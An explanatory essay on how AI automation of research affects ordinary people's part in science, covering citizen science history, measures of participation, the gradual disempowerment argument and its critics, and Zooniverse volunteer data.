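# Automated research and ordinary people's part in making knowledge

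## What taking part in making knowledge means, and how far research is automated

In automated research, artificial intelligence (AI) systems do tasks that researchers or volunteers used to do, from labelling photographs to choosing experiments and writing proofs. For a long time, most of these systems did only one narrow job each. As of December 2026, universities and companies also use AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out many steps of a project with little supervision.

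"Ordinary people" here means people without a research post at a leading university, institute or AI company. They take part in research too. Birdwatchers log sightings, volunteers sort telescope images, and hobbyists work on mathematics in the evenings. Automated research might shrink their part, either because machines take over their work or because a few companies own the best machines. It might also let in people who used to find the work too difficult. People disagree about which effect is stronger, partly because they mean different things by "taking part".

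### The tasks that make up research

Taking part in making knowledge means doing any of the tasks that make up research. These are choosing a question, observing or measuring, sorting the observations into kinds, analyzing them or, in mathematics, writing a proof, checking other people's results, and publishing. A person can do a lot of one task and none of another. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes research in much the same way, as a chain of interdependent tasks that pass between people, AI agents and institutions.

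Ordinary people have done all of them at some time, but some far more than others. Most of their work falls under citizen science, research in which members of the public collect, classify or analyse data, or help to design the study. According to the OECD's *Advancing the productivity of science with citizen science and artificial intelligence*, citizen science has sped up discovery mainly through collecting and processing data, and the vast majority of projects concern wildlife, plants and the environment. Volunteers send in bird records and transcribe historical documents. In Penguin Watch, which monitors penguin colonies with time-lapse cameras, volunteers' readings of the images also help scientists judge how reliable the identification software is.

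There are fewer examples further along the chain. In 2022 David Smith, a retired print technician in Yorkshire, found a thirteen-sided tile that covers a flat surface without its pattern ever repeating. Mathematicians had sought such a tile for decades, and Smith worked with three people with more formal training to prove that the pattern never repeats. It is even rarer for ordinary people to choose the research question. American AIDS activists came close in the late 1980s, when they taught themselves virology and trial design and pressed federal officials into changing how they tested drugs.

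In 2013, the geographer Muki Haklay proposed a four-level scale of involvement for these differences. At the first level, people lend a sensor or spare computing time. At the second, they do simple interpretation, such as picking a galaxy's shape from a menu. At the third, they help define the problem and collect the data, but experts usually do the analysis. At the fourth, which Haklay named "extreme citizen science", they can share in everything from the question to the analysis. The big online projects are mostly at the first two levels.

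### How amateurs lost their place and partly regained it

Before about 1830, hardly anyone was paid to do research. William Herschel was earning his living as a musician in Bath when he discovered Uranus in 1781, and Charles Darwin lived on family money all his life. The word "scientist" dates only from the 1830s, when the Cambridge scholar William Whewell suggested it. Over the following decades universities, starting with those in Germany, built teaching laboratories and made a research degree the normal way into science. The Royal Society of London had admitted many gentlemen with little scientific background, but from 1847 it limited new fellows to fifteen a year and chose them more strictly on scientific merit. Instruments also became more expensive. By 1900 someone without a research post could still send a paper to a journal, but seldom had the means to produce one in physics or chemistry.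 Amateurs continued to contribute where the work needed many observers in different places, as with variable stars, birds and rainfall.

The internet let more people take part. Once a project could show an image to anyone with a browser, professionals could split a job of several years into decisions that took a few seconds each. Galaxy Zoo did this with galaxies in 2007, and Zooniverse, the platform that grew out of it, did the same in many other fields. Volunteers came back in large numbers, mostly as observers and classifiers, and mostly on questions that professionals had already chosen. But short, uniform decisions with recorded answers are also very good training material for a machine. According to the OECD essay, the most common kind of AI in citizen science learns from examples that people have labelled.

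### Three measures of taking part

The simplest measure is the *number taking part*, which is how many people contribute. The *share of the work* is how much of the knowledge produced depends on their contributions. Their *say over questions and results* is how much they influence what researchers study and which claims researchers accept. The three can change independently, as a hypothetical example shows.

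Suppose a museum asks volunteers to name the beetles in 100,000 photographs, and 500 people take part. The next year, the museum installs automatic cameras, which take 2,000,000 photographs. It trains a program on the first year's answers, uses it to identify the beetles in the easy pictures, and gives the 100,000 hardest to volunteers. Twice as many people take part, because hard beetles are more enjoyable to identify.

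| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 500 | 1,000 |
| Photographs in total | 100,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Photographs that volunteers classify | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Volunteers' share of classifications | 100% | 5% |

The museum could truthfully announce that participation had doubled, even though the volunteers' share of the classifications had dropped to a twentieth. Counting photographs is a crude measure of their share of the work. The program learned from the volunteers' answers, so all 2,000,000 identifications depend on them to some degree, and the hard cases may include most of the discoveries. Later identifications would depend less on the volunteers if new versions of the program learned from something else. The volunteers had almost no say over questions or results in either year, because the museum chose beetles and a curator decided which identifications to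 keep. They would have more say if the museum let them pick next year's insect, even if nobody new joined.

Part of this third measure is what philosophers call *epistemic authority*, the standing to have one's claims accepted as knowledge and to judge the claims of others. A person can be right and still lack it. Mary Anning, who dug fossil reptiles out of the cliffs at Lyme Regis in the early nineteenth century, knew their anatomy better than many of the geologists who bought them. The buyers published descriptions of the fossils, often without naming her, and the Geological Society of London did not admit women.

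Today degrees, academic jobs and peer review do much of that sorting, and software has begun to do some of it. The bird database eBird uses statistical models to filter out records of species that do not live where the birdwatcher was, so an unlikely sighting has to pass a software check first. In mathematics, software can help outsiders. A formal proof is written so that a program such as Lean can check every step. If a stranger with no degree posts one, nobody has to trust the author, though mathematicians still judge whether the theorem is worth having.

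### Four ways AI could change participation

Most obviously, a machine can do the task. The OECD essay, whose newest sources date from 2022, already warned that interest and participation might fall as machines took over the heavy data processing, unless projects found new ways to motivate and credit their volunteers. It also gave a hopeful example, in which software discards camera-trap pictures of waving grass and leaves volunteers the ones with animals in them. Whether it matters that people's work becomes unnecessary depends partly on whether that work gave them influence, which is the starting point of the gradual disempowerment argument.

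AI can also erode the skill. Deskilling happens when people lose an ability, or never acquire it, because a machine does the task. Entry-level tasks matter because they are easy enough for newcomers and help them learn harder ones. If a program names every common moth, a beginner may never learn enough to recognise a rare one or to catch the program's mistakes. But a project can also be designed so that AI builds skill. Gravity Spy, in which volunteers look for glitches in data from gravitational-wave detectors, uses AI to train newcomers, and they learn faster.

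Taking part in research also depends on who controls the tools. Some of the strongest systems are unreleased models that only their developers can use, and AI companies' own staff have produced celebrated results with AI, including the Navier–Stokes proof. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), a survey by a pioneer of robot laboratories, lists the concentration of scientific power among the technology's dangers. A few institutions also hold other resources that research needs. Tomašev and colleagues argue that as the cost of producing a hypothesis approaches zero, the money and equipment to test it become the scarce resources. An amateur can use a chatbot to generate dozens of ideas for a drug but may have no laboratory in which to test them.

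AI can also reduce the skill people need to take part in research. Pl@ntNet, which identifies plants from photographs, has let people who are not botanists contribute more accurate records to global databases. A chatbot can explain a research paper, or write analysis code for a hobbyist who once couldn't have started without knowing how to program.

One tool often has several of these effects at once. A plant identification app raises the number of people taking part by bringing in newcomers, but it also lowers experienced amateurs' share of the work by naming plants they used to name for newcomers. Deskilling is harder to see because people who became experts before the app arrived stay expert for decades. Control over the tools may also take away participants' say over questions and results without changing how many take part.

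### How far AI has taken over research by December 2026

King distinguishes four kinds of system. An AI scientific assistant searches literature or analyses data under close human direction. An agentic scientific system runs a whole computational study, from idea to written report. A self-driving laboratory chooses and performs physical experiments within a set domain. An AI Scientist forms a hypothesis, tests it by experiment and revises it. An early example is Adam, a robot that King's group described in the 2000s, which formed and tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes. King thinks the separate components of science can already be automated and that the remaining problem is joining them together. He thinks people still have a better practical feel for experiments and are better at telling important questions from merely tractable ones.

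Progress varies greatly between fields. Tomašev and colleagues expect faster progress in fields where a computer can verify the answer. In medicine, a promising molecule still needs years of human trials, and they cite one estimate that a new drug costs $2.6 billion.

Evidence on the automation of AI research is unusually good because the work needs no patients or field stations and companies have published figures on it. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Soni (2026), in the Reuters article *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, reported that the company's model Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from about 1% roughly half a year earlier. Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the work and was fully autonomous in none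 of it. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's main internal platform. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains leading as making the more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. The 26% deserves some caution because Anthropic was measuring itself and used its own models to do the rating. The rise from about 1% is harder to dismiss, provided the raters applied the same standard throughout.

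An outside check followed in November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate rests on an index that combines many test scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4.

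METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which does not mean that AI does 80% of the research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the result may not carry over to messier work.

Readers outside the company cannot settle these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone who looked only at publicly released models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI). The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. An outsider and an insider could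 therefore each reason well from their own data and reach different conclusions about how fast the field is moving, which is a clear example of unequal epistemic authority. Access changed METR's position too. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

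Results on tests of individual research skills are more mixed. Models are largely able to check published work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives a paper's code and data and tries to reproduce its results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score fifteen months later.

Designing experiments is harder, but models are improving at it quickly. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave eight open-ended problems in AI research to 20 models and 24 human experts. They scored efficiency, so a researcher who matches the best expert's result with half the experimental computing scores twice as high. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that. A year at the current rate would bring a sixteenfold gain. Jaffe and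 Sherburn count picking interesting problems as part of research taste, but they supplied the problems and deliberately did not measure that skill.

AI agents did worse in a study that required more originality. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that human teams had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering. Members of the human teams reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

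That study deserves limited weight because it used only two questions, and reviewers who have already answered a question themselves may judge a different answer harshly. It also dates from July, more than one doubling ago at the pace Jaffe and Sherburn measured. Still, the results are reasonably consistent. Models do best when somebody gives them a problem and a way to score the answer, and less well when they must take an open-ended question to a paper that convinces other researchers.

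This division puts ordinary people at a disadvantage. Most of them take part by classifying, where the problem is given and the answer can be scored. Few have ever helped choose the questions, which people still seem to do better than machines. Observing is a partial exception, because a program cannot identify a beetle until a person or a camera has recorded it.

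## The argument that people lose influence once they are no longer needed

Losing classification work to machines would matter less to ordinary people if their influence did not depend on that work. The best-known argument that influence depends on being needed is about society as a whole. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which companies, governments and cultures come to rely on machines for what people used to do, and so have less and less reason to serve people. This happens without any AI system rebelling or anyone plotting to seize power. A shorter version of the paper appeared at a leading machine-learning conference later that year.

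### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the claim that large institutions serve people fairly well today, partly because people control them and partly because they need people. People exercise explicit control on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. Need works without anyone intending it. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and clerks has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content, even if it never holds an election. Kulveit and colleagues call this implicit alignment, where "alignment" means how far a system does what people want. David Duvenaud, one of the co-authors, said in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit alignment matters more than voting, and that people overlook it because they have never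 lived without it. Their closest real example is countries with large oil revenues, whose governments need less from their citizens and can ignore them more easily.

Explicit control often rests on need as well. A strike only works if the employer can't manage without the strikers.

The next step in the argument is that AI removes the need for people. Earlier machines took over single tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that machines could not do. AI may eventually do nearly all mental work, including any new jobs that appear. For more than a century, about 60% of US economic output has gone to workers. If AI does the work, people no longer receive that money, and they lose influence as customers as well as workers.

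A company whose staff check every decision loses business to a competitor that lets AI decide faster, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. The pressure to replace people can begin before AI can do their work well enough. If people expect a job to disappear, students don't train for it and employers don't train them, and the resulting shortage of skilled workers increases the need for automation. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". They add that where institutions already reward something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did.

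The economy, culture and the state may not correct each other. Companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Government efforts to help people can also weaken their influence. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, its citizens come to depend on it just as it stops needing their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in *absolute disempowerment*, in which people cannot meet their basic needs, and possibly in extinction. In the milder *relative disempowerment*, people live comfortably but decide less and less. Only relative disempowerment matters for who takes part in science.

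### Applying the argument to science

Kulveit and colleagues analyse the economy, culture and the state, but not science in detail. They say that similar arguments could apply to research, call for ways to measure human influence over it, and suggest requiring AI's scientific output to be understandable to people. Any further claims about research are an extension of their argument.

The discussion of culture in *Gradual Disempowerment* comes closest to this topic. It treats beliefs, practices and works of art as variants that compete to spread. So far, every variant has needed people to carry it, so useful ones such as recipes often spread, and the most harmful tended to disappear along with the communities that held them. Once AI systems can also create, pass on and select ideas, some ideas could spread because machines handle them easily. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher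 Tom Davidson disputes much of the paper but praises its point about culture.

Scientific theories are ideas too, but they have to survive experiments, and a wrong prediction fails whether or not a person is watching. Science might therefore stay accurate without people, even though culture would not stay humane without them. But experiments do not check the choice of research questions. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) asks who controls that choice, and points out that climate science is missing from the priorities of Genesis, a US government programme for AI-driven research. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) apply the argument directly to science, warning that a society that no longer understands its science gradually cedes control to the systems it relies on.

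Both kinds of influence exist in science. The AIDS activists used explicit control when they lobbied officials. But drug trials also needed patients, and patients who disliked the rules could drop out or share their pills with others who might be on a placebo, so researchers had a practical reason to listen. AI has not removed that reason, because drug trials still need patients. If the argument is right, patients should keep their leverage longer than people who classify images.

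People who classify things can lose their influence quickly. If the hypothetical museum's beetle volunteers had walked out in the first year, the museum would have had no identifications. In the second year, it would have lost only the hardest 5%. A walkout would still hurt, because those were the hardest cases and the program might need more human answers later, but the museum could wait.

Professional researchers could lose influence in the same way. According to *Quo Vadis?* (2026), the scientist's role can shrink largely to defining the objective, prompting the AI system and supervising it. A person still chooses the question but may now do so alone, whereas the head of a laboratory with twenty staff has to persuade them that a project is worth their time, and any of them can object to a dubious method. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about soldiers and officials, who can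 refuse orders.

### What it predicts for the three measures

| Measure | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Number taking part | Unclear; it could even rise | None from this measure alone |
| Share of the work | Falls as AI takes over tasks | People keep their share although AI could do the tasks as well for less |
| Say over questions and results | Falls after the share of the work does, unless law or ownership protects it | People keep their say for years after their share falls, without such protection |

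The number of people taking part is a poor test of the argument, as the museum example showed. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar pattern among Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, although the cultures remain marginal within modern states. Amateur science could follow the same pattern. A fall in numbers would fit the argument only if a project had recruited people because it needed them and let them go when it no longer did.

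The argument assumes that AI takes over the tasks, so a fall in people's share of the work is closer to a premise than a prediction. The argument also implies that projects which keep people involved at extra cost will lose money, users or prestige to projects that don't. If the projects that keep people involved prosper, competition is weaker than the argument supposes.

A test of this argument should look at whether people lose their say over questions and results after they stop being needed. If a company buys a volunteer-run website and ignores the volunteers while still depending on their work, they have lost influence, but not because they were no longer needed. If they never had any say, their case can't show whether automation takes it away.

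### Whether people had any influence to lose

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2026 essay, challenges the starting claim that institutions serve people fairly well. It cites the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who examined 1,779 US policy issues from 1981 to 2002. They concluded that when a majority of citizens disagrees with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally loses. Science may serve people no better. Heidari and Mohseni grant that scientists and funders choose most research questions with little input from the people affected.

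Kulveit and colleagues can reply that they never claimed institutions serve people perfectly, only that things could get worse. The essay's author agrees with them about the danger and thinks weak institutions would hand over power to AI faster.

For science, though, the objection is a good one. A volunteer who has only picked galaxy shapes from a menu has almost no say to lose, but can still lose a share of the work and be affected when professionals lose influence. David Smith's tile led to a theorem because Craig Kaplan, a computer scientist at a Canadian university, was willing to look at it. If a few companies chose the questions instead of thousands of university researchers, ordinary people would still have almost no direct say, but they would have fewer people to approach with an idea.

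### Keeping control without doing the work

Perhaps people can control research they no longer do, just as shareholders control companies they have never worked in. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a new kind of corporation for AI agents, responds to the worry about disempowerment by saying that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Wiblin put an economic version of this argument to Duvenaud, saying that if people own all the AI systems, the profits go to people.

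Duvenaud answered with two historical examples. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth, and kings who once owned everything became figureheads. He admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why human owners would end up with nothing. His example of kings is also weaker than it looks, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war, the execution of Charles I and revolution, rather than by quietly becoming irrelevant.

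Kulveit gives a more general reply in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. He accepts that states can regulate economies and that culture can influence states. But people who specialise in one of these systems tend to rely on another to fix the problem, without noticing that the other system also needs people less and less. He compares this to a shell game. The reply is strong against anyone who treats regulation as a guarantee, but it doesn't show that regulation will fail.

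Davidson thinks the convincing versions of the argument also require either AI systems that do not serve their owners or power that is already concentrated among a few people. Kulveit disagrees with him about the first condition. Concentrated power alone would be enough for ordinary people to lose their part in science, because a company whose AI obeyed it perfectly could still choose every research question.

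Directing work without doing it is already normal in science. Many laboratory heads rarely run experiments themselves, and Tomašev and colleagues expect human scientists to become "principals" who answer for the work of AI delegates. But a laboratory head controls a budget and equipment. Ordinary people own very little of what research needs, so they would have to rely mainly on law, such as rules that give the public a voice in how agencies spend research money. Such rules can bind public funders but have much less effect on research that a company pays for itself and need not disclose.

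### Whether cheap expertise strengthens outsiders

AI might also give outsiders abilities that used to require an institution. A professor can already ask a statistician or a programmer for help, so a chatbot that does both jobs is more useful to a hobbyist who has neither. Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this, and one of the remedies they suggest is AI delegates that would argue for people's interests.

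Professionals get the same tools, however, and usually more of them. Suppose amateurs produce 10 of every 1,000 results in some field, and AI then makes amateurs 10 times as productive and professionals 50 times. Amateurs now produce 100 results and professionals 49,500, so the amateurs' share falls from 1% to 0.2% even though they produce ten times as much. If the multipliers were reversed, their share would rise to nearly 5%.

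Whether AI narrows or widens the gap between amateurs and richer institutions depends on what was holding each group back. Cheap advice should help amateurs catch up where they lacked knowledge, but richer institutions should pull ahead where the limit is computing power or laboratory time. Tomašev and colleagues think that running AI agents may get cheaper, but that governments may still need to subsidise computing so that scientists in every region can use them. *The Industrialization of Research* warns that science could split between a well-resourced AI tier and everyone else.

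People who rely on AI for expertise can also lose access to it. The University of Oxford's *Computers can help us do science* (2026) describes a hypothetical researcher who is assisted by a company's AI agent. The company might raise the price several times over, withdraw the version the researcher relied on, or close, and the researcher could lose years of work. An amateur without a grant would be even more vulnerable. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, reduce this risk because the supplier cannot take back a downloaded copy, though the user still needs a computer powerful enough to run it.

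### Whether competition is weaker in science, and whether people will resist

The argument relies on competition to make automation necessary, but that pressure seems weaker in publicly funded science. A university department that ignores a cheaper method probably won't go bankrupt, as a company might, and a public funder can pay to involve volunteers because it values public involvement in itself.

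*The Bullshit Machines*, an online course about AI chatbots, describes academic science as competitive, with researchers always looking for ways to get ahead. It quotes Carl Bergstrom and Joe Bak-Coleman, who warn that a scientist who starts by having AI format a bibliography will hand over more work under time pressure. A researcher with a deadline may choose a program over volunteers even if no rival would put the department out of business.

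Competition can also affect which questions get asked. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a follow-up that Douglas and Duvenaud co-wrote, considers teams of people and AI whose output reflects different values than people alone would have expressed. Such teams may still win if they are more efficient. In science, a group that let AI pick the topics most likely to yield papers could publish more than a group that asked people living beside a polluted river what they wanted to know.

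Still, funders and universities decide what counts as success in research, and they can change that more easily than a car maker can change what its customers want. The river group loses if they reward only the number of papers, but it may not if they also reward answering residents' questions. Governments compete with each other over research, though, and one that fears falling behind may have little patience for slower projects.

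In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the broader objection that Kulveit and his co-authors include only feedback that makes the problem worse. In their account, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Historically, people have interpreted new technologies, organised around them and fought over them. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

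Kulveit and colleagues anticipate resistance, but argue that those who resist will lose out to those who don't. Duvenaud told Wiblin that voters would keep electing politicians who promised human oversight, but that competition would keep making those promises ineffective. He offers little evidence for this forecast. Jedlička shows that opposition is likely, but not that it will succeed. The argument is therefore more convincing as an account of a pressure than as a prediction of the outcome. Organised volunteers or determined funders could counter that pressure.

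### Julian Togelius's argument from meaning

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, objects to automated science for a different reason. In December 2025, at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, most members of a panel were discussing how AI could replace people at every level of scientific work. According to *In defence of the human agency*, an essay sympathetic to him, Togelius stood up and called this "evil". He pointed to the young researchers in the room and said that it would take away an activity they loved and a source of meaning in their lives. When someone asked about an AI that could cure cancer, he was prepared to accept that some people would still die of cancer if that kept people from losing meaning in their lives. Many people called him evil when he repeated the point online. NYU Tandon's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes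 his concern more mildly, as a question about the future role of human researchers.

Togelius's argument would hold even if every institution served people perfectly, because it concerns the value of the activity and not the influence that comes with it. Shah (2026), in *In Defense of (Human-led) Science*, makes the related argument that doing science is different from producing it, because the work changes those who do it. Doctoral students learn judgment by arguing over ambiguous data and seeing their experiments fail. But Shah welcomes AI as an instrument and objects only when it replaces the researcher, so his position would mean giving up fewer cures than Togelius's.

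An obvious objection is that the delay would harm patients. About 150,000 people die every day, many from diseases that better medicine could prevent. One commenter on the essay about Togelius would respect people who accepted a higher risk of cancer for themselves in exchange for a more meaningful life, but did not want them to impose that choice on others. Another pointed out that most people never get to do cancer research or anything like it. A cure would still help someone in a crushing job who gets no meaning from laboratory work.

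These replies are hard to answer, because researchers would benefit while patients were harmed. The essay's author responds that cancer is the most sympathetic case, and that people use it to justify making all human intellectual effort obsolete. If so, it makes sense to judge each use separately. A society could automate the search for cancer drugs without automating the study of beetles. How much patients would lose is also uncertain, since faster discovery would not by itself shorten human trials. Heidari and Mohseni add that doctors can use a treatment before anyone understands why it works, as they did with anaesthesia, though they concede that keeping people involved still has disadvantages.

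Another commenter observed that automated science does not forbid anyone to do research either. Paid researchers might lose their jobs, but hobbyists don't depend on a salary. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, and millions of people still enjoy playing.

For many volunteers, however, research differs from chess because they want to help find something out. Someone who sorts galaxy images that a program has already sorted correctly can enjoy the pictures but adds nothing to astronomy. If Togelius is right about what people value, the number of volunteers should fall once they learn that nobody needs their answers.

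## Online volunteers: Zooniverse and Foldit

Zooniverse's volunteers are busier than they were three years ago, although about a third of the platform's projects use machine learning. This suggests that volunteers don't necessarily leave once they learn that a program can do their work. Activity has fallen on Foldit, an online game in which players fold protein molecules into shape. AI took over both of the tasks that made the game famous, and a small group of players now works on other problems.

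### How a Zooniverse project works

A research team uploads images, recordings or scanned documents and asks a question that a newcomer can answer after a short tutorial, such as which animal is in a photograph. Several volunteers answer separately for each item, and software combines their answers. Once an item has enough answers, the platform "retires" it, meaning it stops showing it to volunteers.

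Voting makes up for individual mistakes. If volunteers get a yes-or-no question right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote of five will be right about 94% of the time, and a majority vote of nine about 98%. Real votes gain less because volunteers often make the same mistake, for example when a photo of an antelope is blurred.

Volunteers can still be very accurate. In Snapshot Serengeti, they identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras in Tanzania. *Automatically identifying, counting, and describing wild animals in camera-trap images* (2017) reports that about 68,000 people had made 10.8 million classifications of 1.2 million short bursts of photographs, or nine per burst. According to Nautilus' *How I Became a Crowd Sourced Zoologist*, experts classified 4,000 images as a test, and the volunteers' combined answers were right about 97% of the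 time.

Researchers can analyse these answers directly. They can also train a model on most of them and use the rest to test it on images it has not seen. Galaxy Zoo's scientists tried this, and the project's *Machine learning paper now available* (2009) announced the results two years after the project began.

### Where machine learning comes in

Zooniverse describes four ways its projects use machine learning. Some teams have a program sort the images before volunteers see them, for instance by removing blank ones. Others ask volunteers to label images to train a model that can eventually take over the labeling. Volunteers may also correct a machine's answers, or look only at the images it could not classify.

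Volunteers who label training images do much the same work as Galaxy Zoo volunteers did in 2007, except that the team hopes the work will eventually be unnecessary. Volunteers who correct a machine start from its suggestion, which may save time but may also make a plausible mistake easier to miss. Many projects now have volunteers make such corrections, according to the University of Minnesota (2026), which helps run Zooniverse.

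When a model takes over a task, volunteers sometimes move on to another one. In Etch A Cell, volunteers traced the membrane around the nucleus in microscope images of cells. *Online citizen science with the Zooniverse for analysis of biological volumetric data* describes how the team trained a model on these tracings and used it to mark the membrane in advance for a follow-up project. Occasionally, a volunteer builds the model. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Science*, Fortson, Crowston and colleagues (2024) mention a search for brown dwarfs, faint objects with masses between those of planets and stars, that uses an AI model developed by one of its volunteers.

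Most projects still don't use machine learning. Zooniverse put the share that do at about a third in June 2025, in *Ethical Considerations for Machine Learning in Public-Engaged Research*, and again in September 2026. One reason is that many research groups lack the expertise to train a model, as *Optimizing the Human-Machine Partnership with Zooniverse* (2018) noted. Models also do worse in new places. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) cites a model trained on American wildlife photographs that was only 81.8% accurate on Canadian photographs of the same species. A team with cameras in a new forest may therefore need people to label its pictures first.

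### Kevin Schawinski's prediction

In The Last Word on Nothing's *Is Citizen Science a Flash in the Pan* (2017), Kevin Schawinski, an astrophysicist who had co-founded Galaxy Zoo, described asking the whole internet for help as "somewhat if not largely superseded". He said machine learning had removed the need for half a million people to click on galaxies. He also thought there would soon be too many galaxies for volunteers to sort, since Galaxy Zoo had sorted about a million objects and he expected astronomers to face a billion or a trillion.

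The totals since then do not look like the end of anything.

| Period | Classifications | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo alone, first year (2007–08) | 50 million | 4.2 million |
| All of Zooniverse, 2023 | 65 million | 5.4 million |
| All of Zooniverse, January 2024 to June 2026 | about 220 million | about 7.3 million |
| All of Zooniverse, March and April 2026 | over 10 million in each month | over 10 million |

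The 2023 figure comes from Zooniverse slides that also gave a running total of 780 million. By 29 June 2026 the total had reached one billion, from more than three million volunteers. April's figure overstates the trend, because April is Citizen Science Month and Zooniverse promotes it. Zooniverse (2026) says volunteers had passed 10 million in a month only a few times before, including during the COVID lockdowns. But the average since the start of 2024 is about a third higher than in 2023.

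Schawinski was right about the arithmetic. If each of a billion galaxies needed ten votes, Zooniverse's volunteers would take more than 80 years to classify them all, even if they dropped every other project and kept up 10 million classifications a month. Volunteers now classify a small part of such a survey, and a model classifies the rest. Fortson and colleagues describe a Galaxy Zoo model that learns, almost as the votes come in, which images need a person to classify them.

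He was wrong to think that this would leave volunteers with nothing to do. Galaxy Zoo launched its first project with images from the new Rubin Observatory in May 2026. His argument was also weaker outside astronomy, which has unusually large amounts of data. Zooniverse had 90 active projects in 2023, and a historian might have only a few thousand handwritten wills to work with. The table does give him some support, because Galaxy Zoo alone drew more than three quarters as many classifications in its first year as the whole platform did in 2023.

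### What the totals leave out

The three million figure counts everyone who has ever registered, and many of them may have left years ago. The monthly totals don't show whether newcomers arrived in April or regulars did more. NASA is unusual in giving figures for both people and work. Since 2020, 324,000 volunteers have made 120 million classifications in its Zooniverse projects, an average of about 370 each. If nine in ten of them had stopped after 10 images, the rest would have averaged about 3,600. With that split, a few thousand enthusiasts could raise the total even while fewer new people joined.

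The volunteers' share of the work has probably fallen even as their output has grown. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* reports that the AI platform Conservation AI processed about four million camera-trap images a week at its peak, which is roughly 17 million a month. If every Zooniverse image needs five votes, a record month of 10 million classifications settles only two million images across all subjects. Conservation AI was therefore processing about eight times as many images as all of Zooniverse's volunteers could settle.

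However, most of those 17 million images may never have been available to volunteers. Some conservation groups cannot put photographs online because poachers might learn where a rare animal lives. Like the automatic cameras in the museum example, the program did a great deal of extra work, which lowers the volunteers' share of the total without taking away any of their work.

Volunteers are co-authors on 56 of the 96 papers from NASA's Zooniverse projects. This is real recognition, although a professional usually still decides what the paper is about. Each classification adds one to the billion, whether it is a click to mark a picture as empty or a careful correction of a machine's tracing. The empty pictures are the obvious ones to give to a machine, but an experiment on Snapshot Serengeti suggests that volunteers would miss having them.

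### The blank-image experiment

About 70% of Snapshot Serengeti's pictures contain no animal. Removing them with software, as in the OECD essay's optimistic example, looks like an easy way to save volunteers' time.

Researchers found by accident that showing volunteers fewer blank pictures, those with no animals, might backfire. In spring 2015 MICO, a European research project working with Zooniverse, tried to keep people on the site longer by showing them their favourite animals. Visitors in the test group got 50 pictures, 20 of which contained the two species they had liked most. They left sooner and classified fewer pictures than visitors who got 50 random ones. The extra animals had cut the proportion of blanks from about 70% to about 42%.

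Alex Bowyer, a web scientist at Zooniverse, then tested the effect of blanks directly. For three weeks in July 2015 he randomly assigned visitors to groups in which 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the pictures were blank. A control group saw the usual mix, about 71% blank. Each visitor's set held 70 pictures that earlier volunteers had classified, so Bowyer knew which were blank. The 1,882 people who took part completed 4,204 sessions. Bowyer measured the length of the 1,506 sessions in which he had controlled the mix throughout.

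People who saw more blanks stayed longer on average. If blanks made no difference, chance would produce differences this large only about 15 times in a million (p = 0.000015). Visitors who saw no blanks left significantly sooner than those in the 80% group or the control group, and the 20% group left sooner than the 80% group. No other pair of groups differed clearly.

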